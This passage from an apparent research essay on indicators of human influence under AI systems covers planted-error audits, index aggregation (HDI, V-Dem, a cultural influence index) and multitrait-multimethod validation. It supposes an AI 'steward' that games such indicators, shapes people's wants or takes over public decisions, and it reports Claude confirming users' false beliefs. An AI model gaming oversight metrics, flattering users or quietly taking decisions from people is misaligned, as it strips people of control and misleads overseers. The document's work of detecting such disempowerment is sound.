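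In its test of deferring decisions, the benchmark gives a low score to an assistant that does as the user asks. Someone who wants effective power, in Sen's sense, and has good reason to trust the assistant might reasonably object. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores, and discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or target.

They also compared o3's marks with those of 468 people, who judged 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.583, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. It is hard to say that a model marks agency correctly when people differ this much about the right mark.

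The 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores can change quickly between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. More importantly for an indicator, every test is a single message in English about the user's own affairs. A steward could score 100 per cent by asking good questions and leaving people to choose their own careers, while making every public decision itself.

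### When people's wants adapt

People tend to stop wanting what they cannot have, which weakens every measure that relies on their own judgement. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents want a say in what their schools teach and 100 of them have one, so 600 go without. After an AI system has run the schools for ten years, 100 residents still have a say but only 150 want one, so the number who go without has dropped to 50. Satisfaction has risen a great deal although nobody's influence has changed.

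A steward could also shape people's wants directly, as Nora's husband did in *A Doll's House*. There is already some evidence that AI can do this on a small scale. Sharma et al. cite an experiment by Jakesch et al. in which writing with opinionated language models shifted the opinions in people's texts.

Asking people whether someone has shaped their views would not help much. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs, and some thanked Claude. A resident whose values came from a steward would sincerely say that she acts on her own values, and would get the full 12 points for autonomous motivation on the relative autonomy index.

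But contented people have not necessarily been manipulated. The woman in Chad who does not care about household purchases may be right about herself, and a researcher who overrules her replaces her values with their own. The relative autonomy index is appealing because it avoids this. I would believe answers like hers more readily than I would use them to raise a score. A designer needs a way to check them against something that a change in people's wants cannot alter.

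### Checking what people say

Asking about specific decisions can make answers less dependent on people's wants. The answer to "How much control do you have over your life?" depends on mood and expectations. An interviewer could instead ask, "When the council last changed the bus timetable, did anyone consult you? Did you object? What happened then?" A resident can answer these questions truthfully whether or not she cares about buses. However, people forget, and they never hear about many of the decisions that affect them. A steward might also consult people only on small decisions, so researchers should draw the decisions at random from a full record, weighted by importance.

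Researchers use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, to account for differences in how respondents use the same scale. For example, interviewers might ask people to rate their own say in local government from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal), and then to rate how much say two imaginary residents have. Maria's council holds votes and carries out the results. Tomas can write to an office that always replies politely but never changes anything.

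| Respondent | Own say | Maria's say | Tomas's say | Position after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who lives under a steward | 4 | 5 | 4 | Same as Tomas |
| Ben, who lives in a self-governing town | 3 | 3 | 1 | Same as Maria |

Ana's rating is higher than Ben's, but she puts herself level with Tomas, who can change nothing, while Ben puts himself level with Maria, whose vote counts. Comparing their self-ratings with their ratings of Maria and Tomas therefore places Ben above Ana. This method works only if both respondents understand the descriptions in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to Maria and Tomas. It also cannot correct a false belief. If Ana wrongly thought that the steward acted on residents' votes, she would put herself level with Maria.

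Behaviour can reveal what neither kind of question does. Planted errors, for example, can expose rubber-stamping even when reviewers believe they check everything. Suppose reviewers at a benefits office check 2,000 AI-drafted decisions a month, and testers add 50 with known errors. The reviewers flag 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent. To interpret that figure, the testers also need to know how often reviewers flag sound decisions. If they flag 5 per cent of those, they are detecting some errors, but if they flag 20 per cent, they are doing no better than chance.

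The testers should then track the 10 flagged cases until each has a final decision. If managers reinstate the AI's decision in six of them, the reviewers have corrected only 4 of the 50 errors, or 8 per cent. This rate can be low because reviewers lack the skill or attention to catch errors, or because they lack the influence to get them corrected.

Unlike the override rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch does not fall simply because the AI system improves, since testers decide how many errors to plant and how hard they are to spot. But 50 cases give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent, so the office could not detect a small decline from one month to the next. Reviewers who know about the test may be unusually careful during it. Testers should use invented claimants, so that a missed error does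 not deprive a real person of rent money.

Finally, researchers can compare what people believe they could change with what they could actually reverse. Suppose an interviewer asks 1,000 people who recently received a decision about their benefits whether they could have had it changed. An independent lawyer then checks each file to see whether the claimant could have had the decision reversed without the office's consent.

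| | Could reverse it | Could not reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she could | 300 | 500 |
| Believes she could not | 100 | 100 |

The survey alone would suggest that 80 per cent of claimants have influence over these decisions, while the lawyer's figure is 40 per cent. A friendlier letter from the office might raise the first figure to 95 per cent without affecting the second. Beliefs still matter, because the 100 claimants who could reverse the decision but do not know it are unlikely to try. The most defensible figure is therefore 30 per cent, the share who could reverse the decision and know that they could. With this measure, a false belief can lower the score but not raise it.

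The lawyer's opinion is itself a prediction, and the only sure way to test it is for some claimants to appeal. The method works better for decisions about individuals than for decisions about a whole town, since no single resident can reverse a budget. For a town budget, interviewers would have to ask what would happen if most residents opposed it, and researchers would have to check the answers against the town's rules and what happened the last time most residents opposed one.

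## Combining indicators without hiding a loss of influence

The methods described so far give each society many scores, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers get corrected, the share of decisions that people could reverse, and separate figures for income and health. Ministers and newspapers usually want one number, so whoever produces it has to decide how much a gain on one score can make up for a loss on another. Combining scores so that gains can cancel losses is called compensatory aggregation, and it can hide a loss of influence even when every individual score is sound.

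### Three rules for combining scores

The arithmetic mean of two scores is half their sum, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, and the minimum is the lower of the two. Suppose a region scores 0.7 for influence and 0.4 for welfare, both on scales from 0 to 1. The table shows the combined score under each rule today and in three possible futures.

| | Influence | Welfare | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
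|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| Influence collapses | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| Influence halves | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Influence falls by about a third | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The arithmetic mean rises even when influence collapses. The geometric mean falls when influence collapses but rises when influence halves. The minimum falls when influence halves, but only from 0.4 to 0.35, because welfare is the lower score today, so the minimum does not reflect the first part of the loss. All three rise when influence falls by about a third.

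Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in welfare always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in influence. Under the geometric mean, doubling welfare makes up for halving influence. Under the minimum, a gain in the higher score does not raise the index. If welfare rose to its maximum of 1, the region's influence could fall from 0.7 to 0.1 under the arithmetic mean, to 0.28 under the geometric mean and to 0.4 under the minimum without lowering the index.

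Stricter rules also lose information about welfare. If influence is zero, the geometric mean and the minimum are both zero, whether people live very well or are starving. A government using either could not tell whether a steward that cannot be removed is good or cruel.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, shows what can go wrong when a statistical body changes its rule for combining indicators. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) sets out the old and new formulas. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean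 treated the three as perfect substitutes.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated the value of a year of life implied by the index's new formula. He measured it as the extra income per person that would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, this was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3 per cent of its average income. For Liberia it was $5.51, and for the richest countries about $9,000. The richest country's figure was more than 17,000 times Zimbabwe's, although its income was only 460 times as high. A poor country's index could therefore rise with only a little economic growth, even if its health care system collapsed.

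This happens because the geometric mean depends on proportional changes, and a tiny gain is a large proportion of a score near zero. Suppose a very poor country scores 0.4 for life expectancy and 0.02 for income. If life expectancy drops to 0.36, income needs to rise only to about 0.022 to restore the geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean, income would have to triple to 0.06. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

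The same thing can happen to influence in a poor society. Suppose a region scores 0.8 for influence and 0.05 for welfare, and an AI system then starts making half of the decisions people used to make, while leaving them slightly less poor. Influence falls to 0.4 and welfare rises to 0.11. The geometric mean rises from 0.20 to 0.21, while the arithmetic mean drops from 0.43 to 0.26. A designer who chose the geometric mean because it is supposed to be stricter would miss a loss that the arithmetic mean would show.

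*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) proposed a different formula for the index. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's formula has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. A designer therefore has to check both the trade-offs a formula makes between its components and how it ranks societies.

An index of influence can pass the steward scenarios only if extra welfare never raises its score. Including welfare as a component is therefore unsafe, whichever type of mean the index uses.

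Changing an index's formula can also create an apparent loss when the underlying data haven't changed. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, held the data constant and changed only the HDI's formula. Scores fell considerably for countries that already had low scores, a disproportionate number of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Designers who change the formula for an index of influence need to recalculate every earlier year, or people will mistake the effect of the new formula for disempowerment.

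### Necessary conditions

An index of influence needs a rule for combining its parts, even if it leaves out welfare. The right rule depends on how the parts relate to the whole, and Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues (2016) distinguish two possibilities in *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data*. In the first, the parts are imperfect signs of the same underlying thing, as answers on an intelligence test are, so a researcher can average them. In the second, the parts make up the whole, as life expectancy, schooling and income make up human development on UNDP's definition.

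The political scientist Gary Goertz takes this second view of democracy. In a passage that Teorell and colleagues quote, he writes that competitive elections are not a symptom of democracy and that having them "constitutes what democracy is". If each part is necessary, a high score on one should not make up for the absence of another, and Goertz favours taking the minimum. Others multiply the scores, which gives the same result when each part is scored only as present or absent. For intermediate scores, the minimum depends only on the weakest part, while the product depends on all of them.

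Influence indicators can be related in either way. If two teams each plant errors in the same office's work, their results measure the same power, and averaging them reduces chance error. But a claimant can use a right of appeal only if it exists and she knows about it. In the survey of 1,000 benefit claimants, 40 per cent could have had their decision reversed and 80 per cent believed that they could. The average is 60 per cent, but only 30 per cent met both conditions. The product of the two shares, 32 per cent, is close, and would be exact if people's beliefs were statistically independent of their actual rights. Where records allow it, counting the people who meet every condition is better than using any formula.

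V-Dem uses both approaches at once. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give this formula for the electoral index:

*E* = ½ × (*O* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *X*) + ½ × (*O*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *X*/4)

*O* stands for elected officials, *C* for clean elections, *A* for freedom of association, *S* for the right to vote and *X* for freedom of expression, each scored from 0 to 1. The first half of the formula multiplies the parts because universal suffrage matters little if the elections are fraudulent. The second half averages them because a strong part can sometimes make up for a weak one. For example, Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but unlike Italians under Mussolini, they could join associations, protest and read an independent press.

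Elected officials and the right to vote get half the weight of the others in the average because governments can fake them most easily. Communist states, for example, held elections with universal suffrage but no competition. Even with these weights, Teorell and colleagues found averages as high as 0.77 in countries where the product was zero. A country with those values would have an electoral score of about 0.38.

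V-Dem then combines the electoral index with others, such as the egalitarian component (*Q*) on which Belarus does so well:

egalitarian index = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *Q* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *Q*

The exponent gives a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and perfect equality a combined score of 0.5. With the rounded scores from the *Democracy Report 2026*, Belarus gets about 0.23, Paraguay 0.24 and Ecuador 0.27. This improves on the plain average, which put Belarus above Paraguay. But about 0.19 of Belarus's 0.23 comes from the middle term, which does not depend on elections. A steward that allowed no elections and treated everyone equally well would score 0.25, about the same as Paraguay.

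V-Dem's team intends this result because it holds that equality still has some value when elections are absent. A designer who treats equality only as a condition of influence should drop the middle term and use the simple product *E* × *Q*, which gives 0.12 for Belarus, 0.17 for Paraguay, 0.20 for Ecuador and zero for the steward.

Coppedge and colleagues report that the electoral index correlates at between 0.94 and 0.99 with versions that use other formulas. They explain that this is because the parts of the index mostly rise and fall together in the countries they studied. If an AI system took over decisions while leaving elections and a free press in place, the parts would no longer move together, and the formulas would give different results.

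### Losses in one sector or for one group

Suppose people's influence is 0.6 in each of the economy, culture and the state, the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Ten years later it is 0.9 in the economy and culture but 0.1 in the state. The arithmetic mean has risen from 0.6 to 0.63, although people have lost most of their influence over the state. The geometric mean has fallen to 0.43 and the minimum to 0.1.

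Whether the arithmetic mean is wrong here depends on whether people can use influence in one system to regain it in another. Workers who can shut down the ports may be able to force a government to listen even if their votes count for little, and then the high economic score offsets the low political one. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses tend to spread from one system to the next, in which case the score of 0.1 suggests that influence in the other two may also fall. Calculating an index does not show which is true, and a designer who averages the sectors is assuming that influence in one can make up for its loss in another.

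Counting decisions can hide a loss of influence even before indicators are combined. Suppose people in a region could reverse 600 of its 1,000 public decisions last year. This year a steward takes final control of 50 of those, including tax rates and policing, and gives people the power to reverse 150 others, such as the colours of park benches. The share that people can reverse rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but the designer has to set the weights before anyone knows which decisions the steward will take. The weights also have to reflect what is at stake in each decision, because weights based on how well decisions turned out would make the indicator partly a measure of welfare.

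Averages hide unequal influence between people in the same way. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe one response to a similar problem, a second version of the HDI that adjusts its dimensions for inequality. Heitzig and Potham build the adjustment into their formula for the power of a whole population:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

*I* is one person's power in bits, calculated with a formula based on attainable goals, and the sum includes everyone. The inequality parameter ξ (xi) must be greater than zero, and higher values give more protection to the people with the least power.

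When ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits each, each contributes 2^(−3), or 1/8, so the sum is 1/4 and *P* is 2 bits. If one has 0 bits and the other has 10, they contribute 1 and about 0.001, and *P* is almost exactly 0. The average power is 3 bits in the equal pair and 5 in the unequal pair, so *P* ranks the equal pair higher even though its average is lower. Even if the more powerful person had 100 bits, *P* could not rise above 0 while the other had 0.

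Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total, as long as it does not reverse their ranking. Another is that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful one. A third is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so a tycoon who commands many AI systems cannot raise a region's score by moving there.

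For a given ξ, each person's protection shrinks as the population grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gains can make up for it when at most 2^ξ − 1 other people gain, each starting from 1 bit. With ξ at 1, that means one other person. If two others gain, each needs to reach only slightly more than 2 bits to outweigh the loss. In a region of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20 to ensure that everyone else's gains could never outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A designer who prefers a lower ξ should publish how many people's gains would cancel one person's loss.

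The formula needs a correction before anyone uses it to compare regions. If everyone keeps 3 bits while the population doubles, the sum doubles and *P* falls by a full bit, although nobody has lost influence. Replacing the sum with an average fixes this, and the equal pair then scores 3 bits and the unequal pair about 1. But with an average, the arrival of the tycoon would raise the score again. The sum is probably best for following a fixed group of people over time, and the average for comparing places. Both versions use individual scores, which make voters in a large democracy look powerless, so they suit decisions about one person at a time, such as benefit claims, better than elections.

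### An index of human influence on culture

*Memetic Capture* proposes the Cultural Human Influence Index (C-HII) as a tool for regulators. The index is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to 1, so it has the weaknesses of the arithmetic mean.

| Part | How to calculate it | Does a full score need human choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Production | One minus the share of people's attention that goes to AI-made works | Yes |
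| Selection | Share of decisions about what to distribute that people meaningfully oversee, weighted by audience | Yes |
| Participation | Time people spend socially with other people, as a share of all their social time, including time with AI | Yes |
| Diversity | Diversity of AI output divided by diversity of the region's human output, with a maximum of 1 | No |

The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly works are spread over categories such as language, artistic tradition or values. If people in a region publish equally in four languages, the entropy is 2 bits. A steward that published its own works equally in four languages would also reach 2 bits, so the score would be 2 ÷ 2, or 1, even if nobody in the region could choose, change or refuse any of those works.

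The steward would not need to use the region's languages, since entropy depends on how evenly the works are spread across categories, not on which categories they are. The score could also stay at 1 while culture became narrower. If human authors gave up two of their languages, their entropy would fall to 1 bit, and AI output in only two languages would then be enough for a score of 1. *Memetic Capture* requires a minimum diversity score, and notes that its proposed citizens' assemblies would have to recalibrate this minimum if AI reduced the diversity of human culture.

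Diversity is worth measuring, and the paper gives regulators a reason to care about it, since a varied culture may be harder to push in one direction. But diversity describes what people receive, rather than their influence over it. Suppose all four weights are 0.25, and the region scores 0.7 for production, 0.6 for selection, 0.8 for participation and 0.5 for diversity. The index is then 0.65. Later, production falls to 0.6 and selection to 0.3, participation stays the same, and much more varied AI systems raise diversity to 1. The index rises to 0.675, although people now oversee half as much of what reaches the public.

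The weights could make this worse. *Memetic Capture* proposes that the same assemblies set them, on the grounds that experts should not decide what a culture values. This gives people influence over the index, but an assembly that put 0.7 on diversity and 0.1 on each of the other parts would raise the later score from 0.675 to 0.87. Scores from regions with different weights would also not be comparable, which is a problem for the paper's proposed global dashboard.

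The other three parts come closer to measuring influence, but quality of service can affect them too. In the selection score, human oversight counts as meaningful only if people override the system more often than a set minimum, so this score, like any override rate, can fall just because the system improves. In its example of an AI companion service, the paper predicts that respecting several cultures' ways of expressing emotion would raise the participation score as well as the diversity score. But under the paper's formula, a better companion that drew people away from their friends would lower participation.

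*Memetic Capture* supplements the total with a rule for its four parts. If any part falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, a regulator must review the matter and the companies that deployed the AI must justify themselves. This rule would catch a sudden fall in selection from 0.6 to 0.3 regardless of the total, but it would miss a slow one. If the trigger were 5 points a year and selection fell by 4 points a year, selection would drop from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten years without a review. This is a serious gap because the index is meant to detect gradual disempowerment.

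A minimum level, or floor, would close this gap, but the paper sets one only for diversity, where a steward could get the maximum score. That suits its aim of preventing a single uniform culture. A regulator concerned with influence would need floors for production, selection and participation instead.

### One number or several

A single number allows a complete ranking, whereas with several scores one society may be ahead on one and behind on another. People also pay attention to rankings. Ravallion mentions the many examples that UNDP has collected of the HDI influencing policymakers in developing countries. A table of fifteen scores with no headline number might get too little attention to warn anyone.

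The alternative is a profile, a set of separate scores with a floor under each. In the region that starts at 0.7 for influence, a floor of 0.5 would trigger an alarm in all three futures, including the one in which the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all rise. A second rule should cover slow losses above the floor, such as a review whenever a score is more than 0.15 below its level in a reference year. That year must stay fixed, because moving it forward would lower the baseline after each small loss.

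Any floor is somewhat arbitrary. If it is set at 0.5, an office that scores 0.51 passes and one that scores 0.49 fails, though the two hardly differ. Using many floors also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 scores, each with an independent 5 per cent chance a year of dropping below its floor through measurement error alone, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 per cent. A regulator can reduce false alarms by measuring again before acting. This takes time, but a loss of influence that unfolds over ten years is slow enough to allow it.

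Someone also has to set the floors and defend them. If citizens' assemblies reset them regularly, people who have grown used to deciding less may accept a lower floor each time. Publishing the original floors alongside the current ones would at least make the change visible. A floor also cannot always be an absolute rule. Heitzig and Potham consider requiring an AI system never to let human power fall below its starting level, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. A flood, for example, might force a government to suspend local votes for a month. A floor that triggers a public review and sets a date for restoring the lost power is easier to follow than one that forbids any fall.

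A designer who needs a headline could publish the lowest influence score in the profile with its name, such as "control over policing, 0.1", so that journalists have a number and know where to look. But the lowest of many scores tends to be low partly because of measurement error. If 20 scores all have a true value of 0.6 and a typical measurement error of 0.05, the lowest will be about 0.51 on average. A region that measures more things will therefore tend to look worse, so comparisons between regions need the same list of scores and similar sample sizes.

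Publishing the parts of an index also limits the harm from a misleading headline score. V-Dem (2026) reports the multiplied and averaged halves of its electoral index as separate indices, so researchers who disagree with how it combines them can use either one. An influence index should also publish its parts, and keep welfare separate. Voters might then decide that a much better health service is worth a fall in influence from 0.7 to 0.6. If influence and welfare were combined into one score, that score could rise and voters would not see the fall.

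## Testing separation with correlations

Separate scores for influence and welfare help voters only if they measure different things. An influence index can still measure welfare even if its designer leaves out every welfare item, for example if experts rate a country's influence higher because it has good hospitals. Correlations can reveal this. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

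A single correlation can't settle the matter, though. If influence and welfare correlate at 0.65 across countries, people who have a say may live better, or the same raters may have produced both scores. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a way to tell these explanations apart. They treat every test as a combination of a trait, their word for a construct, and a method, because both affect the score. Method variance is the part of a score that comes from the way of measuring, such as the habits of one group of raters. They cite the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who reported in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Thorndike thought this unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone affects each judgement.

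### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Suppose a designer scores 150 countries on influence and welfare, each by three methods. Experts rate both. Administrative records measure influence by the share of decisions that people could reverse, and welfare by life expectancy. Surveys ask people what happened when they last objected to a decision and how satisfied they are with their lives. The results below are invented.

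| | Influence, experts | Influence, records | Influence, surveys | Welfare, experts | Welfare, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, records | 0.55 | | | | |
| Influence, surveys | 0.50 | 0.45 | | | |
| Welfare, experts | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 | | |
| Welfare, records | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| Welfare, surveys | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to such a table. The first is convergent evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring the same construct should agree well enough to justify further study. The matrix meets this criterion, since the three influence scores correlate with one another at 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the three welfare scores at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65.

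The other criteria provide discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different constructs are measuring different things. Two scores for the same construct should correlate more highly with each other than either does with a score for a different construct measured by a different method. Campbell and Fiske admit that this seems too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often fail it. The invented matrix meets this criterion because influence and welfare correlate at only 0.35 on average when the methods differ, and never above 0.40.

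A score should also correlate more highly with another method's score for the same construct than with the same method's score for a different construct. This is the criterion the expert ratings fail. The experts' influence ratings correlate at 0.55 with the records on influence and at 0.50 with the surveys on influence, but at 0.65 with the same experts' welfare ratings. The gap between 0.65 and the cross-method average of 0.35 suggests method variance. Records and surveys show much less of it, since influence and welfare correlate at 0.40 within each.

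The remaining criterion is that constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. The invented matrix cannot test this, because two constructs have only one relationship and so no pattern. Adding a third construct would help. Campbell and Fiske advise including some constructs that ought to be independent of each other, so exposure to earthquakes would be a good choice. If experts rate prosperous democracies as safer from earthquakes than geologists do, their good opinion of those countries is affecting their judgement.

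A correlation matrix can show that an index is distinct only from the constructs in the matrix. An influence index that is distinct from welfare might still be measuring the competence of the civil service, which would be high under a steward that people could not remove. The designer should therefore add state capacity, which, after welfare, is what the index is most likely to measure by mistake.

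### What a failed criterion means

Measures often fail this test because they share a method, and Campbell and Fiske thought such failures typical of research on individual differences. In one of their examples, researchers measured attitudes to fathers and to bosses by interview and by a checklist of traits. In the interviews the two attitudes correlated at 0.64, which on its own might have seemed to confirm a general attitude to authority. But across methods, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at only 0.08 and 0.19, and the two measures of the attitude to bosses correlated at −0.10.

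Another example is a 1936 study of a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, on humour and on recognising mental states, correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Most of their correlations with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness were higher. The study became the classic case of a test discredited by correlating too highly with something it was meant to differ from. An index of influence could be discredited in the same way if it correlated too highly with measures of welfare.

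Campbell and Fiske saw the matrix as a guide to what a researcher should do next. The designer in the invented case could keep her experts but give them files that describe how each country made a sample of decisions, with the country's name, income and health statistics removed. She could then ask them who could have changed each decision. If the correlation between the experts' two ratings fell from 0.65 to about 0.40, the method variance came mostly from what they already thought of each country. If it stayed near 0.65, the method variance may come from how they use a rating scale.

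All of this assumes that the methods are independent, but in practice they overlap. In one assessment of trainee clinical psychologists, staff ratings agreed best with those of the trainees' teammates, partly because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings. Country experts also read official statistics and opinion polls. If an expert looks up the number of successful appeals before rating influence, her rating will agree with the records partly because it is based on them.

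Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows only that a measure gives consistent results, which is reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Agreement between two language models that rate the same country reports probably falls near the reliability end, since developers train them on much of the same text. A designer who replaced her experts and survey interviewers with two such models would have roughly one method, even if her matrix listed them as two.

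### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, so an unreliable measure can seem distinct from every other measure. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same thing twice in the same way.

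corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of influence × reliability of welfare)

Random measurement error tends to lower the observed correlation between an influence index and a welfare index, which makes the two look more separate than they are. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.80.

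The correction matters most when someone compares two candidate indices. Suppose that influence and welfare truly correlate at 0.80 and the welfare index has a reliability of 0.8. An influence index with a reliability of 0.7 would correlate with the welfare index at 0.60, and one with a reliability of 0.3 would correlate at 0.39, so the less reliable index would look better separated from welfare on raw correlations.

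The correction can also overshoot. If the designer underestimates her reliabilities as 0.5 and 0.6, the observed 0.60 becomes 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. She should therefore report the corrected figure for a range of plausible reliabilities. The correction also removes only random error, so if a shared halo raised the observed 0.60, the correction magnifies that increase too.

A related statistic is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, derived from Campbell and Fiske's matrix. It compares correlations between different constructs (heterotrait) with correlations between measures of the same construct (monotrait). The agreement among measures of the same construct takes the place of the reliabilities. For the invented matrix, the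 influence scores agree at 0.50 on average and the welfare scores at 0.65, so

ratio = 0.35 / √(0.50 × 0.65) = 0.35 / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

Researchers usually worry when the ratio exceeds 0.85, or 0.90 if the two constructs are close in meaning. A looser test requires only that the ratio's confidence interval stay below 1, the value at which the two sets of measures would be indistinguishable. The ratio for influence and welfare is 0.61, which passes easily.

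Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) point out in *HTMT2* that the ratio assumes all measures of a construct reflect it equally strongly, which is rarely true. Their revised version replaces the ordinary averages with geometric means. For the invented matrix the result is still 0.61 to two decimal places, because the correlations within each group are similar.

The ratio looks acceptable despite the fault that the matrix revealed, because the calculation left out the correlations between scores that share a method. Including them raises the ratio only to 0.69. Most studies use just one method, which makes the ratio even less informative. Suppose the designer had used only experts and asked them several questions about each construct. Their answers about influence might correlate with one another at 0.75, their answers about welfare at 0.80, and the two sets with each other at 0.65. The ratio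 would be 0.65 / √0.60, or 0.84, which is just below the stricter limit.

Two constructs that correlate at 0.84 share about 70 per cent of their variation. That much overlap may be acceptable when testing whether two questionnaire scales are duplicates, but it is far too much for an indicator meant to detect influence falling while welfare rises. Designers of such an indicator should set their own limit before they see the data.

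### Splitting a score into its parts

Confirmatory factor models formalize the comparisons that a reader can make by eye in the matrix. The researcher specifies in advance that each score is the sum of contributions from the construct, the method and random error, and a program then finds the contributions that best reproduce all the observed correlations. The constructs are latent variables, meaning that the model infers them from what the scores have in common.

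A rough version needs only arithmetic. If the three methods are independent, influence accounts for 0.55 × 0.50 / 0.45, or 61 per cent, of the variance in the experts' influence ratings. The same calculation gives 50 per cent for the records and 41 per cent for the surveys. Combining these shares with the corresponding shares for welfare, and a correlation of 0.61 between the two constructs, gives the correlation expected between each method's two scores if the method itself added nothing.

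| Method | Expected correlation between influence and welfare scores | Observed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Records | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Surveys | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

If the experts' habits affect both of their ratings equally, method variance makes up about 26 per cent of the variation in their influence ratings. Influence accounts for 61 per cent and random error for the remaining 13. This breakdown is more useful than knowing only that a criterion failed. For instance, it shows that the experts are both the best single source on influence in this matrix and the most contaminated one, so dropping them would be a mistake. The records are the cleanest source, but half of the variation in them has nothing to do with influence.

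The calculation cannot detect a bias that all three methods share. If prosperity makes experts, record-keepers and survey respondents all overstate people's influence, every correlation between an influence score and a welfare score rises, and the increase appears in the model as a real relationship between influence and welfare. This is the most likely bias in an influence indicator. Testing for it requires a method whose results prosperity cannot inflate, such as planted errors or a drill in which an assembly cancels a decision.

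Fuller models have practical problems too. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's logic, with a separate factor for every trait and every method, often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even with data simulated to fit the model. Simpler versions run more reliably but limit the kinds of method effects they can represent, and specialists disagree about which to use. As a result, some applied researchers go back to inspecting raw correlations, and others abandon the approach.

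Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise. They ask several questions for each combination of trait and method, use a factor model only to remove measurement error, and then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the corrected correlations, testing each for significance. They try this on 18,047 students from four countries, with five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in five school subjects. Achievement in different subjects was hard to tell apart, with corrected correlations between 0.68 and 0.82. The links between traits and subjects also varied in ways that standard models, which add the effects of trait and method, cannot represent. The equivalent for influence would be experts who show a halo effect only when rating rich countries. A standard model would spread that bias evenly over all countries.

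School subjects are not really a "method", and Marsh and colleagues argue for treating both sides of the matrix as meaningful. A designer could similarly measure influence and welfare in the economy, culture and the state. She could then check whether people's influence over the state correlates with their influence over the economy or only with how well the state looks after them.

She will not have 18,047 observations, and with 150 countries, a true correlation of 0.35 can easily appear as anything from 0.20 to 0.48. In the invented matrix, the gap between 0.65 and 0.35 is too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.65 and 0.55, on which the failed criterion partly rests, could shrink a good deal in another sample. Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations fall when a sample covers only part of the range. An index that looks distinct from welfare among thirty rich democracies, where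 neither varies much, may look much less distinct across the whole world.

### Disputes over real ratings

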